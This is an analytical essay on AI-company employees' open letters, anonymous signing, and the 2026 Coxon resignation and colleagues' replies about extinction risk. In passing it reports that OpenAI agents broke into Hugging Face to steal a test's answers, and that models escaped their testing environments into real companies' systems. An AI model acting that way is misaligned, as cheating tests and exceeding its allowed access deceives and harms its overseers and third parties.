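Five months earlier, employees of Google and OpenAI had used a joint letter to show each other where they stood on military AI. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The employees wrote that the Pentagon was now pressing Google and OpenAI to allow these uses, and hoped to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes their argument that this could work only "if none of us know where the others stand". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes their aim as "shared understanding and solidarity".

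This fits the theory of common knowledge more closely than anything in the 2023 statements. The employees needed to be sure that staff at the other company would object too, but they did not need to persuade one another that autonomous weapons were dangerous. The organizers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, verified the signatures. More than 200 people had signed by February 26, and nearly 900 by March 10.

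OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway. Fortune's *Google OpenAI employees back Anthropic legal fight military use of AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called OpenAI's approach to the deal "safety theater". The employees had learned their counterparts' views, but executives made the decision. Some employees of rival companies later supported Anthropic in court, so the cooperation continued after the letter.

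### The Superintelligence Statement

Far fewer company employees had signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which made a stronger demand in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The institute also wanted to create common knowledge, in this case of how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed, as did Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

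According to the Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), the signers that November included six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI, or 15 in total. None of them belonged to their company's leadership. Pacing the Frontier had 1,054 signers from the same three companies on its first day, about 70 times as many. Nobody from Meta or xAI had signed the 2025 statement, but the chief executive of z.AI, a Chinese developer, had.

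Concern can't have grown 70-fold in nine months. Organizers recruited company employees specifically for the second statement, which also asked for much less. In October 2025, for example, Dean Ball publicly opposed the first statement's proposed ban, partly because he didn't see how existing research could continue until someone had proved superintelligence safe, as Mowshowitz recounts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. In July 2026, as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, he signed Pacing the Frontier. He wrote that he still didn't know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. He could hold both positions without having changed his mind about the danger or hidden anything the first time.

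### The 267 who withheld their names

A copy of the first day's list, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. The anonymous signers made up 23.5 percent of the total, although some of the most powerful people in the industry had signed by name.

The anonymous signers included employees of all four large companies. Those at Anthropic had little apparent reason to expect to be dismissed for agreeing with Amodei, but they may have worried about a future employer or strangers online. McCoy expected the signature to upset followers who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and took care to reassure them. Other signers may have wanted to avoid calls from reporters, and the most fearful employees probably didn't sign at all. The number of employees who were afraid could therefore be well below or far above the 267 who signed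 anonymously.

In an earlier open letter, from November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees warned their chief executive that the company's approach to AI would do "staggering damage". *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) describes the signers as unnamed. When the open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" had around 450 signatures, about half were anonymous, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*.

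| Letter | What it meant for the signers' employers | Current employees who withheld their names |
|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | Criticized how AI companies treat staff who warn about risks | 4 of 5 |
| Amazon letter, November 2025 | Criticized the company's AI plans | More than 1,000, apparently all |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Urged the companies to refuse a government customer | About half of 450 |
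| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Asked the government for tools that OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted | 267 of 1,134 |

Signers were less likely to stay anonymous when a letter was easier for employers to accept. Anonymity did not fall steadily over time, since the Amazon letter came more than a year after Right to Warn. Four letters about different subjects can't prove that employers' attitudes were the cause, but the pattern fits fear of managers better than a general fear of looking foolish in front of colleagues.

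Most employees didn't sign in any form. Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the number of signers on the evening of July 28 with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are rough. The figure for Google DeepMind is too high, because some of the 199 worked elsewhere at Google, including its cloud business. The staff numbers also include people in sales and recruiting, who had less reason to follow the debate, although a few of them signed. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the statement, or may not have known about it. The low shares therefore don't show that most employees were unconcerned, but the signers can't be assumed to represent their companies' staff either. At most, the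 list showed that every one of these companies had employees who supported the idea, and that some supporters were very senior.

### What it cost to sign

OpenAI said in its endorsement that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it. It hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools. Anthropic said it supported the petition and was glad to see "broad agreement". Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report published by ABC7.

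Altman called the petition "very important." When a reporter asked whether he would discuss "deceleration" with the White House, he said he wouldn't use that word but had talked about the need to pace AI (Mowshowitz, *AI #179 Part 2*). OpenAI had also recently joined Nvidia, Microsoft and others in a letter supporting AI models that anyone can download and modify. That letter asked policymakers to avoid restrictions that might slow development (Scott, 2026). OpenAI could endorse both the petition and the letter because neither required it to do anything.

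The AI Daily Brief reports that critics immediately objected to "virtue signaling" and naivety about China, and complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Scott accepts that many signers were probably sincere, but argues that their employers would be well placed to shape any rules and might end up protected by barriers that smaller competitors can't overcome. He mistakenly writes that the companies had not formally endorsed the statement. Their endorsements strengthen his point, since OpenAI is unlikely to have supported a request that threatened its business.

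The companies' formal endorsements also make it harder to tell from a signature how concerned the signer is. An Anthropic employee could sign out of deep alarm, mild agreement or a wish to fit in with the leadership. The first signers may not have known that their employers would formally endorse the statement, but OpenAI's part in drafting it suggests that it didn't surprise the company's managers.

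Meta's employees had less backing from their company. On the day the statement appeared, Zuckerberg argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for making "personal superintelligence" widely available. He opposed keeping superintelligence in the hands of a few institutions and was surprised that the discussion was "so filled with doom", according to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*. Sixty-two Meta employees still signed on the first day. Their signatures are better evidence than Anthropic's 533 that people were willing to differ with their employer, though they too had senior support. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, wrote under his own name that AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for".

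Soares thought the signers had asked for too little. He called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but said it was still "softpedaling". He wrote that engineers arguing over whether a bridge would collapse wouldn't open a joint statement by saying it could help create better commutes. He would have asked for an option to *stop* before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with his version but thought the word "stop" would have lost the organizers many signatures.

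Nanda signed too, and said he was glad that the need for such an option was "consensus across labs". He had earlier doubted that many employees would publicly call for every company to shut down. The long list of signers doesn't refute that doubt, because hardly any of them had called for a shutdown of every company.

One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that the statement would achieve much. The reader argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023, but this one was addressed to a government that did not want international bodies making decisions about a key military technology. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that credible public signals give officials cover to act on matters they don't fully understand. If so, common knowledge among politicians may matter as much as common knowledge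 among researchers.

### New fears or old ones

The signers had fresh reasons to worry about the speed of AI. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, and became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On July 21, a week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face while trying to steal the answers to a test of their hacking skills. Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally".

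Several signers described a recent change in their thinking, rather than an old fear they had kept from colleagues. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the latest progress had been "a shock" even after three years of measuring what AI can do. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now half wished it were harder. Krueger, who had by then founded the nonprofit Evitable, guessed that many signers felt "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to".

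The break-in alone probably doesn't explain the turnout. The organizers may well have started before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, since a week is a short time to agree on wording that employees of four rivals will sign and to recruit more than a thousand of them. Anthropic's staff were also about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, though the incident had happened at OpenAI. Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI. Its leaders had also publicly asked the month before for a way to pause, so employees there could support the statement without being the first in their company to take that position.

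Even so, norms had changed in one respect. In 2024 no current OpenAI employee signed Right to Warn by name. Two years later Gao and Carroll gave their names and job titles when they warned of a deadly race and a possible ban on AI development. Both went well beyond the text they had signed and beyond anything in OpenAI's endorsement. They still avoided accusing OpenAI of wrongdoing, and it was such accusations that had made Right to Warn dangerous to sign. The dismissals that October gave OpenAI's employees new reasons for caution.

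Some well-informed people had underestimated how much support there was. Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI two years earlier, became more optimistic about how humanity would handle AI and said he had changed his forecasts largely because of that day's news. Mowshowitz took the list as strong evidence that support was greater than people had thought. But neither worked at an AI company. Finding out whether employees had misjudged support at rival companies would have required asking them, before and after July 28, what share of the staff there would back a joint slowdown.

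Calls for restraint increased over the following weeks. In early September Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing ahead regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing. When Schulman signed in July, he had similarly said that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

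## The Coxon resignation of September 2026 and the replies from colleagues

On the evening of September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". The statement that employees had signed six weeks earlier, in July, did not accuse any company of anything. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. He said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

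In his posts he also gave a reason why the public had heard so little. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", but that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for journalists to seem reasonable. "I hear the same people express fear privately", he added, in a passage that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes.

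### What his colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

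Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, posted his own thread, speaking for himself and not the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, although researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

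Hubinger's reply is better evidence than Coxon's post because Hubinger stated his own belief rather than reporting other people's, and he still had a job to lose. But the press quoted neither him nor Marks on whether executives tone down their fears for journalists. Marks gave no figures for the link between seniority and concern. An anonymous staff survey could check that link.

Nolan describes Hubinger's estimate as close to the 10 percent that the typical respondent in AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave for a disastrous loss of control over AI, but that question had no deadline. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate for the next 100 years was 5 percent. If both risks were spread evenly over time, Hubinger's annual risk would be about twenty times the 2023 median. He is evidently far more worried than the typical machine learning researcher, so his agreement with Coxon is weak evidence of what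 the field as a whole thinks.

Amodei told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But Coxon had written that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, while Amodei had written in a September 12 essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The blogger paddo (2026) concluded in *I Agree With Jacob* that the two men disagreed about who should be in control, not about the danger.

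### Fear that colleagues already knew about

Coxon knew what his seniors feared because he had heard them say it. If his account is right, executives were giving outsiders a milder version of a belief that their own staff knew they held. That would be preference falsification rather than pluralistic ignorance, in which worried people don't know that others are worried too. A survey showing Anthropic's employees how worried their colleagues were would have told them little.

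Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI, by contrast, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which would mean that many of them were quiet because they weren't very worried. This can't have been true of everyone there, since 350 OpenAI employees had signed the July statement, and Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had warned against a race to self-improving AI two days before Coxon resigned.

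Coxon thought people at Anthropic understood the danger but kept going because "they believe no one else will act responsibly". He suspected that they sometimes misjudged their rivals, which employees can do even if they judge their own colleagues well. This suspicion is the closest his account comes to pluralistic ignorance. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he described what could feel like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI" and of China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how reckless OpenAI is, and OpenAI's staff make the same mistake about Anthropic, both have a reason to race that better information would weaken.

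It is also unclear how much the executives had been hiding. Amodei had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", and Musk had put the risk as high as 20 percent. Coxon's charge fits Altman, whose Senate testimony in 2025 was mild, better than it fits Amodei. Coxon had spent most of his three years at OpenAI and may have been thinking of people there, but he named no one.

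### News to everyone else

Many people outside the industry were hearing about AI researchers' fears for the first time. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described an online panic as millions discovered that leading AI researchers "routinely debate and calculate" the risk of extinction. The commentator Doyle (2026) wrote in *Will AI kill us all?* that perhaps the biggest surprise was how few people had already known about this. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) recounted that the subject came up in a group chat with other reporters, none of whom covered technology, and that an arts reporter asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

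Researchers may therefore have had something close to common knowledge of one another's concern while much of the public was unaware of it. The public could have learned of it three years earlier, when the extinction statement was on front pages, but some people may have forgotten the statement or assumed that the executives who signed it didn't quite mean it. The replies from current employees were harder to dismiss. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found them more shocking than the resignation, because former employees had made such claims before.

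The size of the audience was also visible. By September 13 Coxon's first post had 169 million views, and X displays that number under each post, so readers could see that a great many others had read it too. (The number counts views, not people. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, which is probably too high.)

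Researchers' estimates of AI risk meant something slightly different to the public than to the researchers themselves. Axios explained that inside an AI company, a 10 percent chance of doom can be a way of expressing great uncertainty, whereas few people would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a remark that people who give such figures are offering "their gut feeling". It also notes that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, AI systems at the time weren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. Someone new to the debate could easily go from underestimating researchers' concern to overestimating it.

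### Marketing, missing details and dissent

Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, reportedly at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Critics had long accused AI companies of warning about their power as a way to advertise it. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, pointed out that the subject had returned to the news just as the companies were about to go public.

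Coxon answered that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Employees there had to stay six months before their first shares vested, and he had left after four. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which was preparing its own offering, but he had accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

His answer doesn't cover Hubinger and Marks, who still worked for Anthropic. But "we do not yet have a plan" is an odd thing to tell investors. Anthropic's official statement to CBS, which paddo quotes, praised "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", which sounds much more like what a company would say before selling shares. The two employees' posts may have impressed some investors anyway, but nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic arranged them.

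Another complaint was that Coxon had revealed very little. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he disclosed nothing about their practices that wasn't already public. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

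The posts offered little evidence of misconduct. To prove his claim about private fear, Coxon would have had to name the people who had confided in him. Forlini, who also wanted "receipts," thought the lack of detail might set a precedent that other researchers could follow more easily, because they could say they were uneasy without having to prove wrongdoing. Hubinger's reply was an example, as it gave a belief and a probability but no documents.

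Other researchers thought Coxon was wrong. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the prospect of imminent extinction "absolutely preposterous" and recommended a rebuttal by Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies. Benthall mocked Marks's phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", asking what could be similarly bad. AI Impacts had earlier had much the same problem with its wording.

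Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the chance of extinction was too low to be worth discussing, but he took smaller disasters seriously, such as AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure. He believed that Coxon was sincere and that a "substantial group" at the leading companies shared his views, but wasn't sure it was a majority. He also thought these companies, especially Anthropic, had a "religious energy" that distorted their employees' judgment. If so, Coxon may have generalized about "the people building AI" from an unusually worried group.

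None of these critics worked for Anthropic or OpenAI. According to paddo, nobody senior at either company said Coxon was wrong. Perhaps few disagreed with him, but a skeptic at Anthropic would have had to contradict the head of alignment science and, from September 13, the chief executive. This silence is as hard to interpret as that of worried researchers was before 2023. Lambert feared that the episode would push opinion toward the extremes, leaving "a very narrow path" for people who believe in AI's risks but don't expect extinction.

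### Robinson, Bengio and the November statement

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit too. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's complaint was about one company's behavior, so his departure shows less about hidden fear of extinction than Hubinger's reply does.

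On October 8, a week after the news that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Bengio issued an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Coxon had urged researchers to "call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning. Nanda had argued the year before that safety researchers could achieve more by persuading managers from inside.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, had just done the opposite of what Bengio recommended by joining OpenAI's board and its safety committee on September 9. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term", and says he joined to reduce the risks. Judging researchers' concern by whether they stayed at an AI company or left would have given the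 wrong impression of his views.

If many people followed Bengio's advice, it would also be harder to tell what AI companies' employees think. Suppose 40 of 100 employees are worried and 20 of them resign. Only 20 of the remaining 80 would be worried, so a survey would show concern falling from 40 to 25 percent even though nobody had changed their mind. The worried employees who stayed would correctly conclude that they now had fewer allies.

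The most pointed criticism of Anthropic came on November 18, in a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 extinction statement Amodei had signed. The signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and objected, much as Coxon had, that it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to the Center's newsletter.

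The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. They included Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, a longtime skeptic of AI doom. Pinker (2026) discussed "the difference between AI safety and AI doom" in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published five days after the statement. A person can think Anthropic is unsafe or hypocritical without expecting AI to cause human extinction, so the 1,000 signatures can't be counted as evidence of concern about extinction.

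### A cascade or separate reactions

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the response to Coxon a preference cascade, in which people reveal hidden views because others have begun to. Paddo agreed, arguing that private beliefs became public because several employees confirmed them at once. Under the threshold model, some of those employees would have been waiting for a colleague to speak first.

| 2026 | Event | Apparent reason |
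|---|---|---|
| September 6 | Pachocki warns against racing to self-improving AI | Came before Coxon's post |
| September 8–10 | Hubinger, Marks and Benton support Coxon | Coxon's post |
| September 9 | Christiano joins OpenAI's board and warns of losing control | A new job and his own view of the risk |
| September 12–13 | Amodei publishes his essay, then says he mostly agrees with Coxon | The summer's security incidents, then Coxon's post |
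| Early October | Robinson's departure becomes public | OpenAI's culture |
| October 8 | Bengio urges safety-minded staff to leave | Unclear |
| November 18 | The Center for AI Safety's statement | Anthropic's conduct, including its decision in February |

Only the replies from Anthropic's staff, and Amodei's later remark, were plainly responses to Coxon. Even the three employees may not have needed him to speak first. In June their company had publicly asked for a way to pause AI development, and more than 500 of their colleagues had signed the July statement. Hubinger was blunter than most people in his position had been, but he was not the first to voice concern publicly.

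Some of Coxon's supporters also knew in advance that he intended to resign. Lambert mentions established researchers who did, and suspects that Coxon asked AI safety groups beforehand to spread the word. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. Lambert considered this ordinary media coordination, not a conspiracy. But support that people agree to beforehand resembles the signatures an organizer collects in private, because it isn't a reaction to a growing crowd.

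The events also had a common cause. That summer, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their testing environments and into real companies' computer systems. Marks cited the break-ins in his thread, Coxon called them evidence of the danger, and Amodei raised the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face at the start of his essay. Several people frightened by the same incidents would have spoken up within weeks of each other even if none of them had been waiting for others to speak.

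Hendrycks, whose Center organized the November statement, was already attacking AI companies on other grounds. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026), dated September 9, warned that utilitarians at these companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. He is unlikely to have written it overnight in response to Coxon, and the November statement may owe more to his own quarrel with the companies than to the resignation.

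A cascade explains the public's reaction better than it explains the researchers'. Jan Leike's similar resignation post at OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's at Anthropic in February 2026 about one million. Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon found a readier audience because most Americans had since turned against AI data centers. Lambert compared earlier warnings to matches struck on ground that was damp until the events of 2026 dried it out. Once the posts began to spread, repetition could make their claims more convincing. Lichtenberg cites Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who use the term "availability cascade" for the process by which a claim seems more plausible the more often people encounter it, whether or not it is true.

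Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to pause AI development, but had started drafting it before Coxon resigned.
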